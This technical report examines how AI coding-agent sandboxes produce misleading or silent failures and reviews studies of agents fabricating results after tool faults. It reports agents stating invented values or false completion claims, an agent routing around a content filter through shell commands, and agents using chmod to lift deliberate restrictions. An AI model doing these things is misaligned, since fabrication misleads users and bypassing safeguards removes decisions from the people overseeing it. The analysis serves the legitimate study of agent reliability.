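In one case from Magpie's catalogue, a user who grants extra read access on Linux loses the use of the shell tool entirely. Suppose the agent works in `~/repos/shop` and needs to look at a neighbouring project. The user allows reads of `~/repos`. From then on every command fails, even `echo hello`, with an error of this form:

`bwrap: Can't create file at …/shop/.claude/settings.json: Read-only file system`

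It takes several steps to get there:

1. The settings hide the home directory, allow reads of `~/repos`, and allow writes to `~/repos/shop`.
2. Claude Code passes these rules to bubblewrap as a series of mounts, each of which places a directory in the command's view of the machine.
3. The read-only mount of `~/repos` lands on top of the writable mount of `~/repos/shop` and covers it, so the project becomes read-only.
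4. Before it runs a command, bubblewrap creates a placeholder for each protected file that doesn't exist yet, so that the command can't create the real one. `.claude/settings.json` is one of these files.
5. The placeholder can't go into a read-only directory, so bubblewrap stops, and the command never starts.

The error names a settings file that the user may never have created, and it doesn't mention `~/repos`. The agent can't investigate with shell commands because those fail too. Listing the neighbouring project by name, instead of its parent directory, fixes the problem. A writable parent directory doesn't cause the error. Magpie now has a check that rejects the bad combination, but Claude Code sets the mount order, and the catalogue still listed the problem in November 2026.

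### Container services and the gateway

Many projects run their tests in containers, so an agent may need `docker` or `podman`. Both commands send requests through a socket to a service with far wider access. Anyone who can use that socket can request a container with the user's folders mounted inside, then read or change them. According to Apache Magpie, a default Podman virtual machine on macOS mounts `/Users`, `/private` and `/var/folders` with write access, and Docker Desktop gives access that is at least as broad.

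Anthropic and Docker give similar warnings. In October 2025 Anthropic used Docker's socket as its example of a socket permission that could let an agent bypass the sandbox. In January 2026 Docker's *Advanced configurations* still offered an option to give a sandboxed agent the host's socket, with a caution that the agent might escape through it. Agents in the current Docker Sandboxes don't need the host's socket, because their virtual machine has its own Docker.

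When Magpie blocks the Docker socket, the agent sees `Cannot connect to the Docker daemon` and a question about whether the daemon is running, which it usually is. With Podman on macOS, the error is about an unreadable identity file, because the command by default connects to its virtual machine over SSH, using a key that the sandbox hides.

To make containers usable again, Magpie runs a gateway outside the sandbox that holds the only connection to the real service. The sandbox connects to two sockets on the gateway, one for each command, and the gateway checks every request against a policy. If the agent asks for a container with `~/.ssh` mounted, the gateway refuses with status 403 and a message that lists the rule and the allowed folders, which is much clearer than most errors in this section.

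The gateway also causes failures, however. It shuts down after four hours without use, and if its restart hook is missing, the next command fails with `no such file or directory`. If the user hasn't allowed the gateway's sockets, the error is `operation not permitted`. On Linux, the gateway also needs the setting that opens all Unix sockets. Some programs that call Docker hide the error message, so the user sees only a 403 and has to read the gateway's log.

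Some work can't pass the gateway at all:

- **Builds with BuildKit**, Docker's newer build system, which talks to the builder in a stream the gateway can't inspect. A plain `docker build` fails wherever BuildKit's `buildx` tool is the default.
- **Tools that mount the Docker socket inside their own container**, because that would hand the socket on.
- **Tools that run `docker inspect` with just a name** to see whether an image exists. They may expect "not found" and get "forbidden".

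The development tool of Apache Airflow, a large project for scheduling data jobs, runs into all three. Under Magpie's instructions, an agent in this case should stop and show the user the logged refusals, without trying another socket or running the tests in some other way that the project forbids. The user can then run the tool from a terminal. The gateway therefore restores ordinary container commands, but a person still has to run tests that depend on such a tool.

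On WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, Linux commands start Windows programs by sending a request to Windows over a Unix socket. Claude Code's sandbox blocks this socket, so `powershell.exe` and other Windows programs won't start. Anthropic advises users to exclude such commands from the sandbox.

### Denials inside the workspace

Three sets of user reports describe writes failing inside the workspace, where users reasonably expect them to work. None of the reports shows that the maker fixed the problem.

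The most thorough report is *Sandbox in Dev Container*, a mid-2026 thread on Cursor's forum about version 3.9.16. The user ran Cursor on a Mac in a dev container, which holds a project's whole development environment. Maven, a build tool for Java, could not write its output. The user reduced the problem to one command, `echo "test" > "foo/test-file.md"`, which failed with `Permission denied` and could leave an empty file behind.

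A reply attributed this to file ownership. Cursor's Linux sandbox can write only to files owned by the user it runs as, and the workspace in a dev container often belongs to a different user. The reply called this a known limitation and suggested changing the files' owner or running the build outside the sandbox.

The user's next tests made that explanation doubtful. Inside the sandbox, the process and the files had the same owner. The sandbox could create files and directories but could not put any content into them, even files it had just created. The same commands worked in `/tmp`, and the sandbox's log showed a rule that allowed writes to the workspace. Unlike `/tmp`, the workspace was on `fakeowner`, the file system Docker Desktop uses to share a Mac's folders with a container. The user suspected a conflict between that file system and the way the sandbox maps user accounts and applies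 Landlock. This fits the tests, but at this point in the thread, in July 2026, nobody had confirmed it and no fix had appeared.

In April 2026, a Codex user on Windows reported that edits had stopped working in part of a project. Codex's editing tool failed with `setup refresh failed`, and a direct write from PowerShell failed with an "access denied" message. Waiting, restarting the computer and switching to another editor didn't help. The same edit worked immediately with the sandbox off.

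The user found that hundreds of files and directories now belonged to `CodexSandboxOffline`, a sandbox account, instead of the user's own account. Each time the sandbox started, it tried to grant itself write access to these directories, and Windows refused. Restarting didn't help because ownership is stored on the disk. The user had to take back ownership with administrator rights, and sandboxed edits then worked. The user suspected that an interrupted session had changed the owner but could not prove it or reproduce the fault.

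In August 2026, another Codex user on Windows could edit existing files in a `Docs` directory but not create new ones. `CodexSandboxOffline` owned that directory too. Someone pointed to the April report, and the user replied that it solved the problem. This is evidence that the repair works, but it also suggests that the underlying fault, or a very similar one, was still present four months later.

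The third report, a post on Google's forum for AI developers titled *Sandbox mode doesn't allow deleting files in the workspace?*, is much less detailed. A user writes that sandboxed scripts could not create and delete a file in the workspace unless the user allowed each subdirectory separately. The user asks whether this is intended, but nobody had answered by the end of May 2026, so the cause could be a policy, a wrong setting or a bug.

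### Policy, missing configuration or defect

The right response depends on the cause, but any of the three causes can produce the same error message. On Linux, all of the failures below produce `Read-only file system`.

| What fails | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `uv tool install prek` | Policy: those tools also run outside the sandbox | Install it from a terminal |
| `mktemp -d`, after a Makefile has cleared `TMPDIR` | Missing configuration | Set `TMPDIR` again |
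| Every command, after the user allowed reads of a parent directory | Defect, set off by a reasonable setting | Allow narrower paths until the mount order changes |

Running the command in an ordinary terminal shows whether the sandbox is involved, but not which of these causes applies. Granting more access is appropriate only in some cases of missing configuration. It removes a protection if the block is a policy, and may have no effect if the block is a defect. For example, Cursor's sandbox already had a rule allowing the writes that failed, and Codex's sandbox could not apply the permission it was configured to have.

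A failure can also move from one group to another. Older versions of Magpie's script allowed writes to uv's tool directory, as if the block were a gap in the settings. Newer versions remove that permission, and a hook removes it from existing projects when the next session opens. An installation that used to work can therefore fail even though neither the project nor Claude Code has changed.

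## When does a blocked action fail without a clear error?

The model receives only the text that the harness returns, so two failures with the same cause can look very different to the agent. The table sorts failures by what the agent receives. The last three rows are silent failures, in which the operation didn't do what the agent or the user asked but returned no error.

| What the agent receives | How it arises | Example |
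|---|---|---|
| A clear denial | The software that refuses the request also writes the message | A gateway refuses to mount `~/.ssh` and names its rule |
| A misattributed error | A program turns the kernel's error number into its own explanation | A blocked socket looks like a missing private key |
| A valid but empty result | The sandbox hides something, and finding nothing is a normal outcome | Git finds no hooks and commits without them |
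| No sign that a setting has failed | The harness accepts the setting, then overrides it or never applies it | A custom temporary directory stays empty |
| Success, for a write that disappears | The write goes to temporary storage or to a separate copy | A file exists in a virtual machine but not on the user's disk |

Clear denials tend to come from software that sits between the agent and the resource, because that software can print the rule it applied. Apache Magpie's container gateway does this, as does the Claude Code permission setting `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. When this setting blocks the built-in Read tool, the refusal includes the path, the project folder and the setting's name, so the agent can ask the user for the right change.

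The kernel returns only an error number, and the program's error message often gives an assumed reason, as with the signed commits in the previous section. The sandbox can also make the real cause harder to identify by changing how a file looks. In a Git worktree, `.git` is a small file that points to the main repository. In March 2026, a user of Cursor 2.6.12 reported in *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree* that the sandbox blocked reads of this file on a Linux machine, so every Git command failed. When the agent inspected the file with `stat`, it appeared to be empty and owned by root, with no read permissions. An agent could easily take that for a damaged worktree and try to rebuild it. The only workaround in Cursor's reply was to turn the sandbox off.

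### How a commit can skip its checks

Git hooks can catch mistakes before they enter a project's history. A `pre-commit` hook might reject badly formatted code or a file containing a password, and a `commit-msg` hook might check the commit message's wording. According to Git's manual, hooks are normally stored inside each repository, but the `core.hooksPath` setting can point to another directory. A developer can set it once to use the same checks in all repositories.

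Apache Magpie offers such a setup, with shared hooks in `~/.claude/git-hooks`. It also hides most of the home directory from sandboxed commands. When the agent commits, the two choices combine badly:

1. The agent runs `git commit`.
2. Git reads `core.hooksPath` and looks for `pre-commit` in the shared directory.
3. The sandbox hides that directory, so Git finds no hook.
4. Git treats a missing hook as nothing to run. It saves the commit and reports success.
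5. After a push, the project's continuous integration (CI) service runs the same checks on a server, and they fail there for the first time.

Step 4 makes sense outside a sandbox because many repositories have no hooks. Git reports a missing hook only when someone runs that hook directly. Inside the sandbox, for example, `git hook run pre-commit` fails with `cannot find a hook named pre-commit`. The `--ignore-missing` option suppresses this error "by quietly returning zero", and an ordinary commit behaves as if that option were always on.

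By the time CI fails, the agent may have added several more commits. A formatting error is still easy to fix, but if the agent committed a password, the push has already copied it to a server. A `pre-push` hook in the same shared directory would not have stopped this, since the sandbox hides that hook too. The user has little reason to suspect a problem, because the hooks run normally in the user's own terminal.

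A CI failure doesn't prove that the sandbox was responsible, because hooks can fail to run for other reasons. Git ignores hook files that lack execute permission. CaptainHook, a hook manager for PHP projects, has a plugin that can overwrite Magpie's shared directory whenever someone installs dependencies, and repositories then stop running their own hooks. Lefthook, another hook manager, avoids this by refusing to install when it finds a global `core.hooksPath`, with an error that names the setting. To check whether the sandbox is the cause, the user can have the agent list the hook directory and compare the result with the same listing from a normal terminal.

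Magpie's fix is to let sandboxed commands read the shared directory and, if it contains only links, the hooks' real location. The directory may stay hidden until Claude Code restarts. Hooks in the repository's own `.git/hooks` aren't affected because they are inside the workspace. Claude Code's default settings shouldn't cause the problem either, since they leave most of the home directory readable. Users who have tightened the read limits are at risk, but Magpie doesn't report how often this has happened.

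### Empty results

Other programs also treat a hidden file as an absent one. In Magpie's setup, if Claude Code fails to apply the rule that allows access to `~/.gitconfig`, `git config --global --get user.email` prints nothing, even though it prints the address in a terminal. An agent could reasonably conclude that the user never set an address and make one up for the commit.

`podman machine list` has the same problem. Inside the sandbox, it prints an empty table even while a virtual machine is running, because the sandbox hides the directory that describes the machine. The natural next step is to run `podman machine init`, which creates a new machine, so Magpie warns users to check from outside the sandbox first.

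An empty result can also come from a fault in the environment rather than a rule. In *Workspace Filesystem Mount & Internal Container Failures on Basic Shell Commands*, a user of Google AI Studio, a service for building applications with Google's models, reported that the agent's scans returned "0 files" for several directories that contained project files. The user suspected that the container had lost its connection to the project's storage during the session. The project built cleanly on the user's own machine, which suggests that the files were fine but doesn't identify the fault.

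Silent failures sometimes have causes unrelated to the sandbox. In *Agent terminal*, a user of Cursor 2.5.26 reported that commands returned exit code 0 with no output, and that the agent's file-reading tool could not find files the terminal had just created. The user attributed this to Cursor's restrictions but then withdrew the report, explaining that Cursor was working in a folder that no longer existed and that the model had misdiagnosed the problem.

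### Prompts that nobody can answer

A blocked action can fail without a clear error when no one sees the approval prompt. Magpie has a bulk task that starts several read-only agents in the background to gather information. With `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` on, each read outside the project needs approval, but a background agent can't answer the prompt. Magpie calls each of these blocked reads a "silent denial". It doesn't say what the main agent then receives, but a likely result is an incomplete summary with no note of what is missing.

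Adding an allow rule doesn't always help. Magpie's commands refer to the home directory as `~`, which Claude Code's check doesn't expand inside a command. The check therefore can't determine whether the path is allowed, and Claude Code stops to prompt the user even if they have already approved the directory. Magpie's workaround is to turn the setting off wherever these commands run, so the user has to give up a protection to make the background agents work.

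A similar gap affects an agent waiting for test results from GitHub. Claude Code's Monitor tool can run a command repeatedly in the background, but always in the sandbox, where the `gh` tool fails on macOS for the reasons described earlier. Magpie describes such a loop as blind. Unless the command passes on `gh`'s error, the agent may keep waiting long after the result has arrived.

### Settings that have no effect

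When a user tries to fix a denial by changing a setting, the harness may accept the change without applying it. The per-project `TMPDIR` setting described earlier fails this way, and users can easily miss the failure because Claude Code does apply other variables from the same file. For instance, a user who checks `CONTAINER_HOST` will find the right value and may assume the rest of the file works too.

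Claude Code's list of additional working directories has a similar problem. It accepts and displays a pattern such as `/tmp/claude-*`, but only literal paths work. The user still gets a prompt for every read in the directories the pattern was meant to cover.

Anthropic describes two more cases in its separate sandbox runtime. If the default settings file doesn't exist, the runtime still starts, but with the network blocked and writes limited to a few built-in paths. Anthropic warns users that a clean start doesn't prove their settings loaded. The runtime refuses to start if the file is invalid, so a typing error inside the file is much easier to notice than a mistake in its name. On Linux, the runtime also ignores write permissions for paths that don't exist yet, so if a user allows writes to a directory that hasn't been created, the denial comes later, when a program tries to create it.

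An ignored setting can also leave the sandbox looser than the user intended. In April 2026, a Cursor user ran the command-line agent without its interactive interface and found that it ignored the project's `sandbox.json`. The file was supposed to block writes to `/tmp`, but the writes succeeded, so the agent saw no error. In *Headless agent -p ignores sandbox.json and generates helper policy with disableTmpWrite:false*, the user traced this to an early check that could wrongly record the sandbox as unsupported, a result Cursor then reused. After the user patched the program, the same file blocked the writes. Cursor replied that the report matched a known bug.

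### Files that exist only inside the sandbox

On Linux, a sandbox can also make missing files appear to exist. The placeholders from the previous section, which stand in for protected files such as `.mcp.json` and `.bash_profile`, are usually `/dev/null`, a device that is always empty. *Preserve ENOENT for missing mandatory deny paths* (n01e0, 2026) explains that the sandbox needs them because bubblewrap cannot leave a path missing and also prevent a command from creating it.

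According to Magpie, `git status` may list placeholders such as `.mcp.json` or `.claude/settings.json` as untracked files when no such file exists on the user's disk. An agent might try to commit these files or clean them up. Magpie advises against both and suggests checking from an ordinary terminal whether a real file is there.

In another agent that uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the placeholders made `git add .` fail. The user vitaliyslion, replying to n01e0, reported an error message that `.bash_profile` was not a regular file. The message was correct about the placeholder, but the user's project contained no `.bash_profile` to fix.

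n01e0's proposed change leaves these built-in protected paths missing and keeps placeholders only for paths that the user has chosen to protect. With the change applied to version 0.0.56 of the runtime, vitaliyslion's `git status` was clean and `git add .` worked. The cost is that a sandboxed command could then create one of the protected files if it didn't already exist. Anthropic had not merged the change when vitaliyslion tested it.

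### When two tools see different files

Placeholders can also make an agent's tools give conflicting results, because Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed shell command may list `.mcp.json` while the Read tool should report that the file doesn't exist.

A sandboxed command can save a temporary file that a later command can't find. Claude Code sets its own `TMPDIR` only for sandboxed commands, and commands outside the sandbox keep the value from the user's shell. If a sandboxed command saves `$TMPDIR/results.json`, a later command outside the sandbox will look for it in a different directory. Writing the file inside the project avoids this.

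The best-documented mismatch between an agent's tools comes from Cursor, whose cloud agents work on a copy of the repository in a virtual machine. In August 2026, a user reported in *Cloud agents* that for roughly the first 5 to 15 seconds of a session, the file-reading tool returned files from the repository's default branch, even though the user had started the agent on another branch. Terminal commands showed the correct branch the whole time. The mismatch was unrelated to sandbox rules.

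To test this, the user created a branch with an extra line in `README.md` and a new file called `probe-marker.md`. The agent's first read returned the README without the extra line, and its second returned `File not found` for the new file. Seconds later the terminal showed both the line and the file, and from then on the reading tool did too. The user saw the problem five times, once during real work. That time, four automated code reviewers started within nine seconds of each other on the same commit, and two of them followed an older version of their instructions while the other two followed the current one. There was no error, and when the user checked later, every tool showed the current version.

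Cursor first suggested running a shell command before any read. This worked in one test but failed in another, where the command finished before Cursor had switched branches and the next read still returned the old file. Shell commands also could not fix the definitions of subagents (helper agents that a main agent can start), because these load at the beginning of the session. Cursor later changed the reading tool to wait for the branch switch and asked the user to test again. It still advised keeping subagent definitions on the default branch and rebuilding the environment after each change. The user's tests are good evidence for the original fault, but the thread contains no test result for the repair.

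Stale reads can also occur in virtual machines on a Mac. A post on Apple's developer forum, *Limitations for virtiofs and com.apple.virtio-fs.automount and Virtualization.framework*, reports that once a macOS virtual machine has read a shared file, later changes made to that file on the host don't appear in the machine. New files from the host do appear, and edits made in the machine appear on the host. If an agent edited a file on the host and ran its tests in such a machine, the tests could run against the old code. The post is about macOS virtual machines, so it may not apply to sandboxes that run Linux.

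### Writes that disappear

A user working directly can usually see where a file goes. But an agent chooses the files itself, as *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, so the user may not learn where it saved something until they look for it.

A write can succeed and still never reach the user. A container normally keeps its changes in its own layer, and removing the container deletes that layer. Only directories the user has connected to outside storage survive. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can write anywhere in its virtual machine but shares only the project directory with the host. If it saves a report in the machine's home directory, it can read the report back, but the user won't find it on their disk. Some sandboxes give a command a temporary file system in memory, which is deleted when the command ends. Any file written there is gone when the next command runs, even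 though the write returned no error.

Claude Code can also fail to save its configuration when a container is connected incorrectly to permanent storage. Eclipse Foundation's *Troubleshoot Claude Code configuration persistence* describes one way to keep the configuration between sessions in a container workspace, which is to connect `.claude.json` to a file on a storage volume. If that file doesn't exist yet, Kubernetes, which manages the containers, creates a directory with the same name instead. Claude Code can't save its configuration to a directory, and nothing inside the container can replace the directory. The user has to create the file in advance or copy it in from another location.

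User reports of missing files are harder to interpret. In *Bug report : Incorrect file-creation confirmation when generated CSV was not actually created*, a Codex app user writes that the agent claimed to have created two spreadsheet files, but the user could not find them. Shell commands had returned success codes, while directory listings were empty or unusable. The report lists a fault in Codex's environment as one possible cause. However, the user had the report drafted in the Codex app, so this diagnosis may be the agent's own guess.

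According to *Antigravity bug*, a May 2026 report about Google's coding tool Antigravity, the tool reported success when the user pressed "Accept all" but wrote nothing to disk. The user searched every branch and found no commit that had ever contained the component the agent claimed to have built. The component therefore wasn't committed and later deleted, but Antigravity may have lost a real edit, or the agent may never have made one. In both this report and the previous one, the user was missing a file that the agent had described as finished, but neither report establishes that a sandbox discarded it.

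### A rejected write and five retries

Other controls can leave an agent just as uninformed as a sandbox. *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident that led them to build a more reliable write tool. An agent was writing a technical report about the data that coding tools send over the network. The draft included example web requests with the access keys removed except for the prefix `sk-ant-`, which marks a real Anthropic key.

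A content filter in the harness matched that prefix and rejected the whole document. The agent received no error that identified the cause in a form it could act on. It sent the identical text five more times, which took about two minutes and several thousand tokens, then wrote the document in pieces through shell commands instead.

Agyemang and colleagues call the rejection silent, but the retries suggest that the agent had some sign the write had failed. They don't say what the sign was, but it did not point to the filter.

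The agent had permission to write to the folder, so more access would not have helped, but removing the prefix would have. Still, the agent was in the same position as one facing an unexplained sandbox denial. Something outside the model had stopped the write, and the agent could not tell whether the cause was the text, the path, the disk or a temporary fault. It therefore had no basis for deciding whether to retry or try something else.

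The shell commands succeeded, presumably because they did not pass through the same filter. This did no harm because the keys were already gone. If the document had contained a real key, the same workaround would have saved it to disk, and the agent would have bypassed a safeguard it had not detected.

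## What do agents do after a tool call fails?

After a failed tool call, an agent can try again, try another method, tell the user, or carry on as if the call had worked. Carrying on does the most harm, because the user gets a false answer with no warning. Researchers study these choices by breaking agents' tools on purpose. None of the experiments below ran an agent inside a commercial sandbox, but one used real file permissions, so it comes closest to showing how a sandbox denial affects a task.

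### An experiment with known answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents 30 tasks in a test environment called RetryRealistic. Each run started in a fresh directory with real files, SQLite databases and a local web server. The agent had eight tools, including a file reader, a shell limited to 24 commands, and a database query tool. The shortest solution to each task took two to seven tool calls. Every task had a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it.

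A run with a fault went like this:

1. The task named one call as the target, such as reading a particular file.
2. The fault struck the first time the agent made that call.
3. If the agent repeated the call, the result depended on the fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared half the time. The other six faults never cleared, so the agent had to find another route or report that it couldn't get the data.
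4. After at most 20 steps the run ended, and a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the agent's final answer with the known one.

For permission denials, the researchers removed all access rights from the file before the run, so the kernel refused access with the same kind of error that a Landlock sandbox produces. For most other faults, software between the agent and its tools imitated the error that the real component would return.

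The judge sorted each run into one of three outcomes:

- **Correct:** the agent gave the right result, by whatever route.
- **Fabricated:** the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.
- **Honest failure:** the agent reported that it could not get the result, stated no result, or gave no answer.

The last label is generous, since it also covers an agent that used up its steps and said nothing. But the three outcomes are easy to tell apart. Two judge models agreed on 94% of the same 216 runs when choosing among these outcomes, but on only 67% when naming the agent's type of misbehaviour, such as a retry loop or drifting off the task.

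### Results by model and by fault

Four models each completed 525 runs with a fault, or 2,100 in total.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

A model that usually recovers from a fault may still give false answers when it doesn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. About half of Haiku's failures were false answers, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek-V4's.

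The next table combines the four models and sorts the runs by fault.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data, with no error | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | A real refusal from the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
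| Timeout | An error; may clear on retry | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | An error; may clear on retry | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | A refusal from the server or tool | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Nonzero exit code | A failed command | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | An error about a missing item | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | An error; may clear on retry | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

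Partial data produced the most false answers in every model. In one run, the correct total revenue was $48,750, but the agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported 32000.00 as the total "across all rows". The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance when the full result had only one row.

Permission denials had nearly the opposite effect. Agents almost never completed the task, but they usually didn't invent an answer either, though 15.3% of runs with a permission denial did end in fabrication. This suggests that an agent will usually leave the task unfinished when a sandbox clearly denies access, but is more likely to give a wrong answer when the sandbox hides some data and the rest looks complete. Suppose a user asks how many services still call an old function, and the sandbox hides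 two of the folders that contain them. A search returns a plausible list, and the agent counts it and reports a number that is too low.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. By their calculation, though, the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance. The published results also cover only runs with a fault, so they include mistakes that a weak model would have made without one.

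### Changing only what the tool returns

Different faults hit different tools, so the comparison above could partly reflect which tool failed. To rule this out, Kaynar and colleagues took 27 tasks and changed only what the target call returned, keeping the call itself and the fault's persistence the same.

| Returned by the same call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
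| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated answers more than twice as often when the tool returned partial data as when it returned a denial. This is the study's best evidence that the returned content itself causes false answers. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and in 33% with a denial, even though the denial stated plainly that the data was unavailable.

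Empty results were only slightly worse than denials, by about 12 runs out of 324, a difference that could be chance. This may not hold in a sandbox, because the experiment's tasks were about data that existed, so an empty result should have looked suspicious. An agent has no such clue with the hidden Git hooks described earlier.

Agents recovered from 60.5% of the injected denials in this experiment, but from only 6.6% of the real permission denials. This is probably because an injected denial affected only one tool's call, so agents could still reach the data with another tool. A file without access rights is closed to every tool that runs as the same user. Most sandbox denials are like the real permission denials because sandbox rules cover every command inside the boundary, though Claude Code's built-in file tools may still reach the blocked files.

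### Visible errors and plausible values

Two other experiments with different models and tasks also found that agents handle a visible error much better than a wrong result that looks normal.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested only how a model reports a failure. They made the model call a tool for a fictional company record, such as an account balance, and the tool never returned a usable value, however often the model tried. They then counted dishonest answers, which were either fabricated values or refusals that gave a false reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt typical of deployed agents, gave none in 172 cases where the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success without a usable value, the rate depended on what it returned:

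| Returned with a success status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The highest figure, 45.3%, is less alarming than it looks because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model passes on the placeholder as the answer. A user who reads that their balance is `[REDACTED]` will notice the problem. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is far more dangerous, but the figure doesn't separate the two cases.

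Truncated data was the safest of these six cases but the most dangerous fault in RetryRealistic. In the six-case test, the requested value was missing, so the model had nothing to report, whereas in RetryRealistic enough rows remained to calculate a total. A sandbox that hides part of a directory tree is more like RetryRealistic, because the agent can still produce a count or a summary from the remaining files.

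*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Agents noticed an explicit error in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may just reflect a habit of raising doubts.

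*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a smaller comparison, injected 12 types of fault into five agents' tool calls. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent again confidently used incorrect tool output.

None of these tests included the misattributed errors that earlier sections described. An agent that reads `No private key found` will probably realise that the commit failed, but it may still tell the user that the key is lost. RetryRealistic would presumably count that report as an honest failure, because its grading checks the requested result and not the agent's diagnosis.

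### Does retrying help?

Kaynar and colleagues counted how often an agent repeated the same visibly failing call when the fault never cleared. The pattern they found differs from what we would expect if agents made things up because several retries had failed and they were running out of steps.

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
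| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Most fabrication happened in runs with hardly any retries, but this doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication. Partial data is the most dangerous fault, and a call that returns it counts as successful, so runs with this fault tend to fall in the first row, with the fewest retries, whatever the agent does. Among permission and login denials alone, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

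The researchers therefore looked separately at partial and malformed data, and counted every repeat of the affected call. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The researchers use the term "silent ingestion" for an agent accepting damaged data the first time it sees it and basing its answer on that data. Only 55 runs repeated the call more than once, too few to show whether checking again would have helped. In this experiment, repeating the call would have returned the same damaged data, so an agent would have needed a different source to find the error.

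Retrying after a sandbox denial is mostly a waste of time because the rule will still be there. But an agent that gets `Temporary failure in name resolution` can't know that a sandbox rule caused the error, and the message suggests a temporary problem, so one retry is sensible.

Agents tend to change the arguments when they retry a tool. In Kraishan's trials, they called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault, but repeated an identical call that many times in fewer than 2% of trials. The five identical writes in the content-filter incident described earlier may therefore be unusual. Changing the arguments helps if the agent made a mistake in the call, but not if the host is blocked.

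### The effect of written reasoning

Agents often write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% and honest failures fell by about the same amount.

Fabrication increased in all four models and for every fault, rising from 38% to 52% with partial data. The researchers think writing gives the agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it. Even with that chance, the agents missed the problem in more than a third of the runs with partial data.

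Kraishan's results seem to suggest the opposite. He compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated tool results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often.

One experiment removed an agent's written reasoning and kept the model the same, while the other compared models with different training. In the comparison between models, the judge saw only the tool call, its result and what the agent said next. If a reasoning model noticed a fault in its private reasoning and changed course without saying so, the judge would have recorded that it noticed nothing. Unreported noticing would also fit the more frequent changes of action, though the experiment can't confirm it. The difference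 was clearest in the Qwen models and small in the DeepSeek pair.

Written reasoning thus seems to protect against some fabrication, but choosing a reasoning model does not reliably provide that protection. RetryRealistic also supports this. DeepSeek-V4, the only reasoning model it tested, fabricated least overall but still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

### When agents may repair file permissions

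RetryRealistic normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. In another test, Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction for the 24 tasks with a permission denial, so agents could use `chmod` to give themselves access to the file. DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. The error message was enough for the stronger model to identify and remove the obstacle, but the weaker one rarely managed to.

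The same repair would not work against most sandbox denials, because `chmod` changes a file's access rights but not Seatbelt or Landlock rules, and it can't make a read-only mount writable. The closest equivalent is to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, which Claude Code and Cursor may offer to do. An agent that can fix permissions with `chmod` would probably use this option often, and many blocked tasks would then succeed.

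Whether that is a good outcome depends on why the sandbox blocked the action. The researchers had removed the access rights only for the test, and restoring them harmed nobody. A user may have removed them to protect the file. The rise to 81.9% is therefore evidence of how well a capable agent can get around an obstacle, including a deliberate one. An agent that reports the denial and asks for access takes longer but leaves that decision to the user.

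### Giving up too early

An agent that stops and honestly reports a failure can still be making a mistake, if the fault was temporary or there was another way to do the task. Two benchmarks describe agents that stop too soon.

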